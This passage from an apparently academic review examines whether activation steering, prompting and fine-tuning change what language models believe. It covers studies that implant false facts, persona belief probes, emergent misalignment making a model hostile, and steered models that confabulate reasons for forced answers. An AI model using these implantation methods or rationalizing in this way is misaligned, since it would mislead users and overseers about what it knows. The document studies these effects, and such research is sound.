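An experimenter can get the same output without the added token by steering the second token so that its value is 6 and its weight is 3, since (4 + 18) / 4 is also 5.5. The second token then contributes as much as it and the added token did together. This works only if the vector can change the token's weight separately from its value.

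This doesn't contradict Mishra and colleagues, because the activations still differ and only the attention head's output is the same. The match is also fragile. The attention weights depend on which token is attending, so a vector that matches the prompt for one token may not match it for the next. In OLMo 3 7B, the error grew as the attending token's activation moved away from the set for which the match holds, and it tended to grow with more prompt tokens or more steered positions.

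Their practical method, prefix steering, applies an ordinary difference-of-means vector for one or a few tokens and then stops. They tested it on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, and giving the final answer to a math problem in one of two formats. For each model and task, they used 50 examples to choose a layer and strength that kept at least 80 percent of the model's general performance. Steering only one or five tokens generally damaged the model's other abilities less than steering throughout. Prefix steering worked even for the format of the final answer, which the model writes only after a long stretch of reasoning.

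Once the vector is no longer applied, something else must carry its effect. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the vector may produce a lasting "belief-like" state, or that the text the model writes may carry the effect. In one of their examples, steering the last token of a harmful request made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse. A refusal is the obvious continuation after that word. If the text carries the effect, the model soon behaves as it would with any prompt that contained the same words. Researchers could test this by giving the unsteered model the same opening and comparing how it continues.

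The coin-toss experiments of Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's own text isn't the only thing that can carry the effect of steering. The experimenters wrote all the text that followed the vector, so altered activations must have carried the effect through the neutral passage.

### Whether an unnatural state can be a belief

Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by stimulating it from outside. The comparison fits if a vector merely makes the model produce certain words. But suppose stimulating someone's brain left her convinced she had locked the front door. She goes to bed without checking, tells her husband it's locked, and is surprised to find it open in the morning. Most people would say she believed it, although the belief had a strange cause. She would also count as believing it under accounts that define belief by what a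 state does, including functionalism and Schwitzgebel's dispositional account. The theorems are about which activations text can produce, so they can't establish whether a steered model has a belief.

States that no prompt can produce make it harder to draw conclusions about ordinary behavior from steered behavior. For example, researchers usually check Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use by steering. If the vector works through a hidden pathway, the experiment shows that changing the representation can change the output, but not that the model normally relies on it. Similarly, the success of Luikham's deception vector doesn't show that Llama has a tendency to deceive that text could bring out. Mishra and colleagues likewise argue that a successful steering attack in a safety test isn't evidence that a user could get the same result with a prompt. It isn't evidence against that either,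 since a long series of examples did change Llama's behavior in their own experiment.

How much this weakens a conclusion depends on the vector. We can learn more about the prompted model from Heyman and Vandeputte's imitation than from a strong vector at a single layer, because the imitation keeps activations close to those that a prompt produces. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and repeat the intervention in different contexts. Repeating it would also help show whether the steered model believes anything. If a vector makes a model assert a claim in one conversation but has an unrelated effect in another, the model doesn't hold that claim the way people hold beliefs, even if a prompt could have produced the same activations.

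## Whether prompted models believe what they are told to say

Most cakes bake at about 350°F. If a system prompt tells a model that professional bakers use 450°F and a user asks what temperature to set, the model will probably answer 450°F, but that only shows it can repeat its prompt. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked what else should change if the model believes the claim. It should also use 450°F when it writes software for a smart oven, account for faster oven wear when it estimates a bakery's costs, and defend the figure when someone disputes it.

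Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how far an implanted claim behaves like the model's ordinary knowledge, and they measure it in three ways. Generality is how much the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning. Robustness is whether the model maintains the claim when it examines its own answer or an opponent argues against it. The third measure uses probes to check whether the model represents the claim internally the way it represents true statements.

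### Implanting a false fact

The researchers chose 24 false facts and grouped them by how plausible a model would find them.

| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the model's training data end | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
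| Events after the model's training data end | 5 | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

The cake claim is in the egregious group. In the full version, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Each fact came with detailed invented background, because a claim alone doesn't specify what else would be different if it were true.

The researchers implanted the facts in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods. For prompting, a Claude model wrote 20 system prompts, each as convincing as it could make it, and the researchers used whichever produced the strongest apparent belief. This gave prompting a better chance than a bare instruction would have. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which finds a layer that stores an association, such as the one between cakes and 350°F, and changes the weights there so that the model associates cakes with 450°F instead.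 For synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook pages and other documents that treated the claim as true, and the researchers trained Llama on these mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

### Reasoning from the claim

To test generality, the researchers set practical tasks, such as the oven software, and asked about each claim's consequences without mentioning the claim. For the cake claim, one such question was about heat safety in commercial kitchens. They also asked for Fermi estimates (rough calculations built from assumptions), such as a bakery's annual budget for maintaining equipment. Another model judged whether each reply fitted the false account or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous replies.

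Prompted models and document-trained models both used the implanted facts, except for the egregious ones, in most of the practical tasks, and both carried them into indirect reasoning. Directly edited models mostly didn't. One of the subtle facts, presented as a 2018 discovery by a fictional Dr. Elena Marconi, is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether finance students should take psychology courses, the prompted model recommended them and cited Marconi's research. The user hadn't mentioned Fibonacci, so the model was doing more than reciting an answer.

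But a model can mention a claim without relying on it. In one Fermi estimate, a user asked how much tuition northeastern universities earn from degrees that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model cited the Fibonacci effect as a reason for growing interest in such programs and estimated $23 million. The directly edited model never mentioned the effect and estimated $23.4 million. The document-trained model estimated $66 million, including research partnerships. These are single replies to a question with no firm answer, but the false fact seems to have had little effect on the prompted model's arithmetic.

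### Dropping it under pressure

The robustness tests separated prompting from document training much more clearly. In one, the researchers told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they showed it a passage containing the implanted claim, said the passage came from a model with false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with the passage. In a third, they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Document-trained models mostly kept the claim in all three tests unless it was egregious, while prompted models gave it up far more often.

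Kansas voters rejected the amendment, but the prompted model at first said that it had passed by 52 to 48 percent. When the researchers asked it to find the error, it replied that the amendment had failed, gave its real name and correctly put the opposition at 59 percent. Given the same request, the document-trained model objected to a minor detail about a six-week ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

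When the debate opponent attacked the prompted model's story as inconsistent, without supplying the true result, the model apologized and conceded that its account was "problematic". It never said that the amendment had failed. This looks more like giving in to a persistent critic than remembering the facts. But a general habit of giving in can't be the whole explanation, because the document-trained version of Llama argued back against the same kind of opponent.

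The message about fine-tuning was untrue for the prompted model, which nobody had fine-tuned, and it conflicted with the system prompt. The model may just have followed one instruction instead of another, so Slocum and colleagues also tried a milder message that only asked the model to scrutinize its knowledge before answering. This message still made prompted models much less likely to assert the false claims, and it hardly affected document-trained ones.

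More time to think didn't undo document training either. The researchers implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and encouraged it to reason critically for up to 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through in 10 percent of cases or fewer. In one case it noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes, then settled on 450°F anyway.

Fine-tuning a model on documents doesn't guarantee that it will treat their claims as true in every setting either. One model that had learned the false law of gravity this way used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as the error when asked to criticize a passage that stated it.

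### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on multiple-choice questions with known answers and applied it to questions about the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false answer as true and the real answer as false, except for the most egregious facts. By this measure, a prompted model seems to believe what its prompt tells it. But the message about fine-tuning changed the probe's readings along with the model's answers, lowering the readings more for prompted claims than for trained ones.

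In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any single direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had left alone. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones implanted through document training: all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

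A probe can detect a difference that isn't disbelief. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on features that respond to how normal or unusual something is. The 20 true facts came from the same kind of documents, which partly controls for this.

### Acceptance, belief or pretense

Prompted models reasoned from a claim and then gave it up when someone questioned it. This resembles acceptance more than belief, and the tests that distinguish the two in humans mostly support this reading.

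| Test | What prompted models did | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the claim hold across contexts? | They used it in code, in estimates and in four other languages, but always with the prompt present | Unclear |
| Can the model adopt it on request? | Usually, but less readily if it was egregious | Acceptance |
| Does it guide unrelated reasoning? | Yes, even several steps away | Belief, or acceptance for the whole conversation |
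| What ends it? | A request to be skeptical, or an argument that supplies no new facts | Acceptance or pretense |
| Does the model still track the real facts? | Yes, it could state them when asked to find the error | Acceptance or pretense |

The model's ability to recover the real result in Kansas is the hardest finding to reconcile with the view that it believed what it was told. Someone who thought the amendment had passed couldn't give the true margin of defeat just because she was asked to look for a mistake. Soter's account of acceptance, in which the original belief remains but stops having its usual effects, predicts this pattern. The probe results are less clear. While the prompt was in force, the standard probe classified the real answer as false, so it gave no sign that the original belief was intact, but the stricter probes could still distinguish prompted falsehoods from truths.

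The scrutiny test can't distinguish a model that a prompt has persuaded from one that is pretending. When Slocum and colleagues explicitly told a model to pretend that a false fact was true, it also did well on direct questions and badly when asked to scrutinize its reasoning.

Tests with consequences might separate belief from pretense better, as they do for people. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing, and proposes using harmful beliefs, which a model might refuse to role-play. Slocum and colleagues tried something similar, putting models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. The pretending model then asserted the false claims much less often than the document-trained one, at least when the claims were subtle or concerned events before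 the end of its training data. Similarly, the participant who pretended there was a burglar made sure that no police would come. A fair comparison between acceptance and pretense would require putting the model with the persuasive prompt in the same situations.

Training can also teach a model only to pretend. The researchers labeled every synthetic document as false and found, surprisingly, that this weakened only the egregious beliefs. They then trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend that the fact was true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the fact. They suggest that the training changed only a role-playing part of the model and left its normal, truthful character unchanged.

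### When a prompt contains evidence

The case for acceptance is weaker when a prompt gives the model reasons to change its mind. Slocum and colleagues gave the unmodified Llama a fictional web search tool that returned the full false account of a topic, and its answers moved strongly toward that account. The same text had less effect in a system prompt. Its effect was in between when it came from a user, and was larger when the user sounded more authoritative. A person who read a detailed report from a good source might reasonably change her mind too. The prompt may also be the only information the model has about events after its training data end.

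Training may also affect how firmly a model believes what it reads. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that the rate of belief in held-out facts rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of the number of facts used in training. This suggests that training could deepen the shallow effect that prompting had in earlier experiments.

### A model that plays Darwin

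A prompt can also give a model a whole outlook instead of a single claim. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black used personas based on ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected false statements the character would have believed and false statements on matching topics the character would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have believed that an invisible substance called the aether carries light, but not that the Sun goes around the Earth. Both statements are false, so a difference in how the model treats them should come from the persona.

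The researchers tried four ways of producing the personas, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a system prompt describing the character, the period and the limits of the character's knowledge. The second was a series of up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the person. The third was persona fine-tuning, which trained the model on 300 replies in character. The fourth and most intensive was character training, which started from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer replies that fit this description over its own usual replies, and then trained it on descriptions the character gave of itself.

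The fifth change, included for comparison, was emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that training a model to do one narrow, harmful thing, such as writing insecure code, could make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice, after which it gave harmful or hostile answers to 6 percent of general questions, up from none. For this model they used a different set of false statements, some of which denied or excused historical atrocities.

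To compare the results, they put the probe's scores on a common scale, with 0 for the average false statement and 1 for the average true one. If $s$ is a statement's score, and $\mu_F$ and $\mu_T$ are the averages for false and true statements, its calibrated score is

$$z = \frac{s - \mu_F}{\mu_T - \mu_F}.$$

The lift is the calibrated score after the change minus the calibrated score before it. A lift of 1 would raise a typical falsehood to the score of a typical truth.

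The researchers also adapted two tests from Slocum and colleagues. In both, they put a false statement in the model's own earlier reply. In one test, they then objected that many experts disagree, and another model judged whether the tested model defended the statement. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the statement, and the judge model assessed whether the tested model reasoned consistently from it.

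| Change to Llama 3.3 70B | Probe lift | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Models given a system prompt or biographical examples defended the characters' false beliefs even less often than persona fine-tuned models, which did so 14 percent of the time. Prompted models answered in character every time they were asked who they were, so their low rate wasn't due to a failure to adopt the character. The result for biographical examples is less certain, because even with 32 of them the model took on the right identity only about half the time.

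A model could also withdraw a claim and remain in character. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the fine-tuned Darwin asserted that the aether fills all of space. When challenged, he said that he was no physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty. The real Darwin might have said much the same, and the system prompt described a modest man who acknowledged uncertainty. But modesty alone can't explain why, across the 15 personas, fine-tuned models defended 65 percent of the true statements that their characters would have believed but only 14 percent of the false ones.

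### How much deeper the other changes went

Character training had a wider effect than the lighter methods. It made Llama more willing to defend its character's mistakes and 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern truths. A real change of outlook should affect both kinds of statement, but the lighter methods produced no comparable drop in the probe's scores for truths that the character's period rejected.

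The lift of +0.12 for character training isn't strictly comparable with the others. Elsewhere in the paper, it appears as the difference between the two kinds of falsehood at layer 30, whereas the figure for emergent misalignment is a direct change at layer 56. The difference for character training at layer 56 was +0.20. Both character training figures are larger than the effect of persona fine-tuning.

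The row for emergent misalignment also combines different statements. The lift of +0.28 is for claims that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible for them, while the behavioral rates cover all 13 categories of statement, including factual errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany." The misaligned model defended those errors at high rates too, although their probe scores hardly moved. Some of its firmness therefore seems to be a general tendency to stand by falsehoods. The model defended only 35 percent of ordinary truths, so it wasn't simply stubborn about every statement.

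With the same number of examples and the same training settings, a Llama model trained to play Ada Lovelace defended 3 percent of her false beliefs, while the misaligned one defended 46 percent of its false claims, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview. Under the persona selection model, however, emergent misalignment is presumably a change of character too. If so, some changes of character alter what the model represents as true, and a method's effects aren't necessarily shallow just because it works through a persona.

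### The protection gap

For prompting and biographical examples, Sturgeon and colleagues mainly report a different quantity, the protection gap. If $\Delta_B$ is the change in the probe's score for false statements the character would believe, and $\Delta_R$ the change for those the character would reject, then

$$\text{protection gap} = \Delta_B - \Delta_R.$$

On Llama, this gap was +0.86 for the system prompt and +0.93 for persona fine-tuning. These numbers can't be compared directly with the lift of +0.05, because they use the probe's raw scores instead of the scale from 0 to 1. The gap can also be positive when no falsehood has moved toward the truth. At layer 30, for example, the system prompt lowered the scores of the believed falsehoods by 0.91 and those of the rejected ones by 1.88. The gap is therefore −0.91 + 1.88 = +0.97 because the believed falsehoods fell less, even though both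 kinds now look more false than before.

For the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the researchers also calculated the gap on the calibrated scale, which gives a better idea of its size.

| Method | Raw gap, Llama 3.3 70B | Calibrated gap, Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Biographical examples | +0.46 | +0.03 |
| System prompt | +0.86 | +0.03 |
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.93 | +0.09 |
| Character training | +0.56 | +0.05 |

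The system prompt moved the two kinds of falsehood apart by only about 3 percent of the distance between typical falsehoods and typical truths. Even so, the probe score was associated with whether the fine-tuned Llama personas defended a statement. The chance of a defense was about 7 percent for statements scoring one standard deviation below average and about 27 percent for those scoring one standard deviation above.

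### Why the probe results seem to conflict

Slocum and colleagues' standard probe classified prompted falsehoods as true, and Lampinen and colleagues found that a long conversation could reverse a factuality direction. But when a prompt made Llama play Darwin, Darwin's mistaken beliefs still looked much like other falsehoods. Differences between models can't explain all of these conflicting results, because the cake and Darwin experiments both used Llama 3.3 70B.

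The contents of the context may explain the difference. The persuasive prompts stated the false claim and supported it with invented evidence, and in the chakras conversation the model itself had been making such claims. A prompt that describes a Victorian naturalist needn't mention the aether, so the model has to infer what he would have believed. Researchers could test this explanation by adding an argument for the aether to the Darwin prompt and applying the probe again.

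There is better evidence that the topic matters. Slocum and colleagues found that egregious claims were the least likely to register as true, and many of the historical mistakes contradict equally basic science. In the conversation experiments, the reversal appeared only on questions about the topic under discussion, and general facts kept their normal scores.

The groups also put the statements in different places. Sturgeon and colleagues used a message from the user, where a statement needn't express the model's own view, while the other two groups used the model's reply. Sturgeon and colleagues report that using the model's reply instead made no significant difference, but give no figures for the comparison.

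A long conversation might also have an effect that a short prompt can't. The Darwin study found the same average protection gap at layer 30 with 10 biographical examples as with 32. But those examples were about the character's life, not the disputed claims, so we can't infer from them what a longer discussion of the aether would have done.

The studies trained their probes on different kinds of text. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on plain sentences outside any conversation, then applied them to sentences in a chat. On ordinary facts in the chat format, the layer 56 probe gave a true statement a higher score than a false one about 92 percent of the time. The probes at layers 24 to 30 did no better than chance, which makes the layer 30 results for prompting hard to trust. Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on multiple-choice answers in a chat. When they applied it to ordinary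 chat replies, it gave prompted claims only moderate truth scores, but it was also inaccurate on the unmodified model, so this comparison is weak evidence. Lampinen and colleagues found that retraining their probe changed the result for opposite day but not for the long conversations.

The simplest next step would be to apply both Llama probes to both sets of prompts. If the probes agreed, the difference in results would come from what the prompts do to the model. If they disagreed, it would come from the measurement.

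Neither the comparison of implanted facts nor the comparison of personas includes activation steering as a way to change a model's beliefs, and a search found no later study that puts steering through the full set of belief-depth tests. Slocum and colleagues did steer a model, but for another purpose. They measured the average difference in activations between a document-trained model and the original on unrelated web text, then added it to the trained model, whose output came to resemble the synthetic documents. This shows that fine-tuning had left a trace of the claim even in the model's processing of unrelated text, but not whether adding such a vector to a model that hadn't been trained on the documents would make it believe the claim.

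## Whether steered models stand by and reason from what they say

A higher truth-probe score after steering doesn't by itself show that a belief has changed, because a vector that points the same way as the probe raises the score whatever the model does with it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, steering moved a sentence from (1, 2) to (4, 2), and the score from a probe that uses only the first number rose from −1 to +2. The probe now classifies the sentence as true. But if the model chooses between TRUE and FALSE using only the second number, its answer can't change, because that number is still 2.

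A second probe, fitted to other data, helps only if its weights don't overlap with the steering vector. If the vector is (3, 0), the reading of a probe with weights of (1, 1) would also rise by 3 automatically. Adding the vector wouldn't change the reading of a probe with weights of (0, 1), so any change in that reading at a later layer would come from the model.

Moving the original probe to a later layer doesn't remove the problem either, because the residual stream carries the vector to that layer. Suppose the next few layers add (0, 1) to the sentence whether or not it is steered. The steered stream is then (4, 3), and the probe still reads +2 even though no layer has responded to the steering. If the layers instead added (1, 1) to the steered sentence, the stream would be (5, 3) and the reading +3. The unsteered reading would still be −1, so steering would raise it by 4. The vector itself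 accounts for 3 of that, and the model's response accounts for the other 1, which is the only part that is evidence about the model.

Behavior is better evidence of a change in belief than internal readings are, provided the vector wasn't built from that same behavior. A vector built from statements labeled TRUE and FALSE will tend to produce those labels. A change of belief should also affect behavior that the contrasting texts didn't contain, such as checking a claim, withdrawing it or drawing conclusions from it. A model's activations can move toward a new persona while its text keeps parts of the old one. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) used repeated adjustments to push the activations of a model playing a nurse toward another persona. The text took on some of the new persona's anxious tone, but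 it still mentioned IV lines and included "I'm a nurse, not a baker".

### Taking back a wrong answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured whether a model retracts a wrong answer it has just given. Some questions asked for a politician born in a particular city, such as New York City. Others gave a parent's name and asked for the celebrity child. The researchers put one of the model's own answers, such as "Hillary Clinton" to the New York question, at the start of its reply and let it continue. They kept a wrong answer only if the model had shown elsewhere that it had the knowledge to reject it, for example by naming a different city when asked where Clinton was born.

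The models seldom corrected themselves. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26 percent of its wrong answers about birthplaces, and the other models did so less often. To find out why, Yang and Jia trained probes on 2,400 quiz questions from three public datasets, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones written by GPT-4 Turbo. Applied to the models' own answers, the probes predicted poorly whether an answer was correct but much better whether the model would retract it. A model mostly stood by a wrong answer when the probe classified it as true, even though the same model could recognize the mistake in a separate conversation. Yang and Jia call what the probes measure the model's "momentary belief". They distinguish it from uncertainty, which predicted retraction barely better than chance on all three measures they tried.

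They then built a difference-of-means vector from the same quiz questions, pointing from wrong answers to correct ones. They added or subtracted it only at the last token of the answer, so later tokens were not steered. In Llama, they did this at layers 6 to 14. Another language model judged whether the reply withdrew the answer, and it agreed with a human on 77 of 80 examples. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that each model withdrew.

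| Model and question type | No steering | Steered toward "incorrect" | Steered toward "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, birthplaces | 26% | 93% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, celebrities | 15% | 77% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, birthplaces | 11% | 84% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, celebrities | 3% | 70% | 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B, birthplaces | 13% | 76% | under 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B, celebrities | 2% | 74% | 0% |

Steering also affected whether the models went on to check their answers. On the birthplace questions, without steering, Llama ended its reply right after the name in 74 percent of cases. Steering toward "correct" raised this to 99 percent. Steering toward "incorrect" cut it to almost zero, and the model instead went on to give details such as the person's birthplace and profession, which could expose a mistake.

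To check whether the vector only stopped the model from writing a period, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue in every case. This alone raised Llama's retraction rate on birthplaces from 26 to 57 percent, which suggests that the model fails to retract many mistakes only because its reply ends too soon. But steering still made a large difference, raising the rate to 97 percent in one direction and lowering it to 32 percent in the other.

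They also traced how a change at one token could affect the words after it. Steering could change how much attention the answer receives or what attention heads retrieve from it. Steering toward "incorrect" did slightly increase attention on the answer. To find out which change mattered, they copied one component at a time from a steered run of Llama into an unsteered one, keeping the added "is". Copying the attention weights of the 48 most affected heads raised retraction on birthplaces only from 57 to 59 percent. Copying the vectors that heads retrieve from the answer's last token raised it to 98 percent, about the same as steering itself. On the celebrity questions, copying the retrieved vectors reproduced less of the effect, with a retraction rate of 56 percent, compared with 82 percent under full steering. The steering vector seems to work largely by changing what attention heads retrieve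 from the answer.

### How much this says about belief

These experiments are among the best evidence that steering can change something like a belief. The quiz questions contained no retractions, so the vector had no pattern of retraction to reproduce. When Yang and Jia built a vector from retractions instead, it worked less well, and 57 percent of the retractions it produced on the birthplace questions were awkward continuations of the name, such as "'s friend". The belief vector also kept working when the wording changed. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama to follow each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", the original vector still controlled which verdict the model gave, and the model kept to the new wording.

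The same vector also affected arithmetic. Yang and Jia collected 188 word problems that Llama had got wrong, had GPT-4.1 mark the first mistaken token, and steered toward "incorrect" at that token and the nine before it. In one problem, a computer restarts partway through a download, which then has to begin again. Llama had calculated the time for only the remaining 60 percent. When steered, it wrote the same figure, then noted that the download had to start over and used the full size. Steering toward "incorrect" led to the right final answer in 38 percent of the problems. Steering toward "correct" did so in 18 percent, so part of the improvement probably came from disturbing a calculation that had gone wrong. We would expect the 20-point difference if the model had come to doubt the step it had just written.

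Still, this is a very limited kind of belief. The vector concerns one answer in one reply, whereas a person who doubted that Clinton was born in New York would express the same doubt in another conversation. The direction may also track whether an answer would be marked wrong, much as Lampinen and colleagues suggested that their factuality direction tracked which answer was appropriate to give. In OLMo, the vector at its usual strength worked mainly by influencing the next word, and Yang and Jia had to more than triple the strength to get an effect after "is". In Llama-3.1-70B, probes again predicted retraction better than correctness, though less accurately than in the small models.

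Judging from the retraction figures for Llama, steering toward "incorrect" also made it take back about 87 percent of its correct answers about birthplaces, up from 3 percent. This is harder to explain, because a person who doubted a correct answer and then checked it should regain confidence in it. The steered model may have invented a different birthplace to support its doubt, in which case it was at least reasoning consistently. But if it gave the right birthplace and still rejected the answer, the steering vector determined the verdict regardless of the check.

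### Answers that precede the reasoning

Some models settle on an answer before they write out any reasoning, so researchers can steer that early answer and see how the written reasoning changes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters. The yes-or-no tasks were to spot anachronisms, judge whether an action is socially acceptable, judge whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and decide whether a conclusion fits a short logic puzzle. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activation at the colon. Their probe was the direction from the mean activation for "no" answers to the mean activation for "yes" answers.

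They scored the probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. The best probes scored at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social judgments, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 on the logic puzzles. Most of the models needed written reasoning to do well on the puzzles, so it makes sense that the answer wasn't yet available at the colon.

The reasoning written in a model's reply can often override the answer the model started with, even where the probe was almost perfect. When the researchers replaced the reasoning about anachronisms with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 14 percent of their answers. When they replaced it with similar reasoning that contained a mistake, the models changed 52 to 78 percent of their answers.

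Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it toward the wrong answer by adding the probe direction at every token of its reply. This flipped more than half the answers. Random vectors of the same length flipped fewer, though strong ones generally approached 50 percent, the rate we would expect from guessing. Larger models resisted random vectors better. The flipped answers and the reasoning behind them provide some evidence, but the probe's own reading during steering would not have, because the probe and the steering vector were the same direction.

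For replies where steering had produced a wrong answer, the researchers had GPT-5 mini judge whether the stated premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. To test its consistency, they had it judge 200 randomly chosen replies twice. The table shows the first set of judgments.

| Label | Premises | Does the conclusion follow? | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | At least one false | No | 108 (54%) |
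| Confabulation | At least one false | Yes | 47 (24%) |
| Non-entailment | All true | No | 40 (20%) |
| Sound reasoning | All true | Yes | 5 (3%) |

Sound reasoning cannot lead to a wrong answer here, so those five labels must be mistakes. The second set of judgments matched the first in 81.5 percent of cases. The sample also mixes models, tasks and steering strengths, so these percentages describe the sample as a whole rather than any one setting. Hallucination became relatively more common as steering got stronger, which suggests that some of it came from general damage to the model's reasoning.

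In an example of confabulation, Qwen 2.5 1.5B was steered toward "yes" on a puzzle about three golfers. Mya finished below Ada, Mel finished above Ada, and the question was whether Ada could have finished first. The model wrote that because Mel finished above Ada, Ada finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada had beaten them both. In an example of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

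### Reasoning from a belief or rationalizing an answer

A steered model that confabulates may be reasoning honestly from beliefs about the facts that steering changed, or it may be supplying reasons to fit an answer that the vector determined. The text would look the same either way. A person can do something in between, becoming convinced of a conclusion first and then inferring what else must be true.

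Random damage to the model's beliefs can't easily explain the golf example. A model can reject a statement by denying almost anything, but to accept that Ada finished first, it needed one particular false step, which it produced. Cox and colleagues take errors that fit the answer this well as a sign that the model could still reason and was using that ability to support an answer it already had.

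But the vector was also acting on every word of the reasoning. When the researchers translated the probe directions into the words they most promote, they found general ideas such as "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social judgments. Constantly pushing the model toward such an idea could bias each sentence it writes, so that its reasoning supports the conclusion even if the model has no plan to justify it. In an informal experiment, the activations of the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 were edited to try to replace the fact that the Moon is rock with the claim that it is cheese. The model confirmed the claim and fluently made up a history of the theory going back to ancient Greek astronomers. We can't tell from such a reply whether the model is reasoning from a new belief or justifying an answer it was forced to give.

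Non-entailment is more informative. The model that called limes the cheapest fruit evidently still had the fact available, used it in its reasoning, and gave the opposite answer. Cox and colleagues point out that something other than the written argument must produce the answer in such cases. This is hard to call belief, because a belief about the limes should affect the premise as well as the answer. The conclusion did not follow from the stated reasons in 148 of the 200 replies, counting hallucinations. When a vector acts throughout the reply, a forced answer therefore explains more of the results than a changed belief does, although some of the confabulations may be exceptions.

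Results differed for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model trained to work through problems in writing. The probe still scored above 0.9 on anachronisms, but steering along the probe's direction changed barely more answers than a random vector did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models depend more on the steps they write and less on any early answer. They tested only one reasoning model with one steering method, but the result shows that researchers can read an answer from a model's activations without being able to control the model through it.

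### Taking the vector away

None of these experiments had anyone argue with the model. A next step would be to give steered models the challenges that prompted models usually fail, such as an opponent who disputes the claim. But if the vector stays on during the argument, the model may keep defending the claim only because the vector is still steering it.

As an invented example, suppose the log odds that an unsteered model will assert a claim are −2, and a vector adds 4. The steered model then has log odds of 2 and asserts the claim 88 percent of the time. Suppose an objection lowers the log odds by 1. If the vector is still on, they are now 1, and the model repeats the claim 73 percent of the time, which looks like conviction. If the vector is off and none of its effect remains, they are −3, and the model repeats the claim only 5 percent of the time, so the apparent conviction came entirely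 from the vector.

The control is to steer the model until it has made the claim, then switch the vector off before starting the argument. Language models store some of what they compute for earlier tokens to avoid processing them again, so these stored results remain altered after the vector is switched off. The experimenter can keep them, or discard them and have the unsteered model reread the conversation. A full test would compare both options with a condition in which the vector stays on.

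| During the challenge | What can support the claim |
|---|---|
| Vector on | The vector, the altered activations and the text |
| Vector off, stored activations kept | The altered activations and the text |
| Vector off, conversation processed afresh | The text alone |

A drop from the first condition to the second would measure the effect of continued steering, and a drop from the second to the third would measure the effect retained in the altered activations. Any effect left in the third condition would come from the model reading its own words, and an experimenter could produce that effect without steering by writing the claim into the reply. A search found no study that has run all three conditions on a false claim that someone then disputes, though several have run parts of the test.

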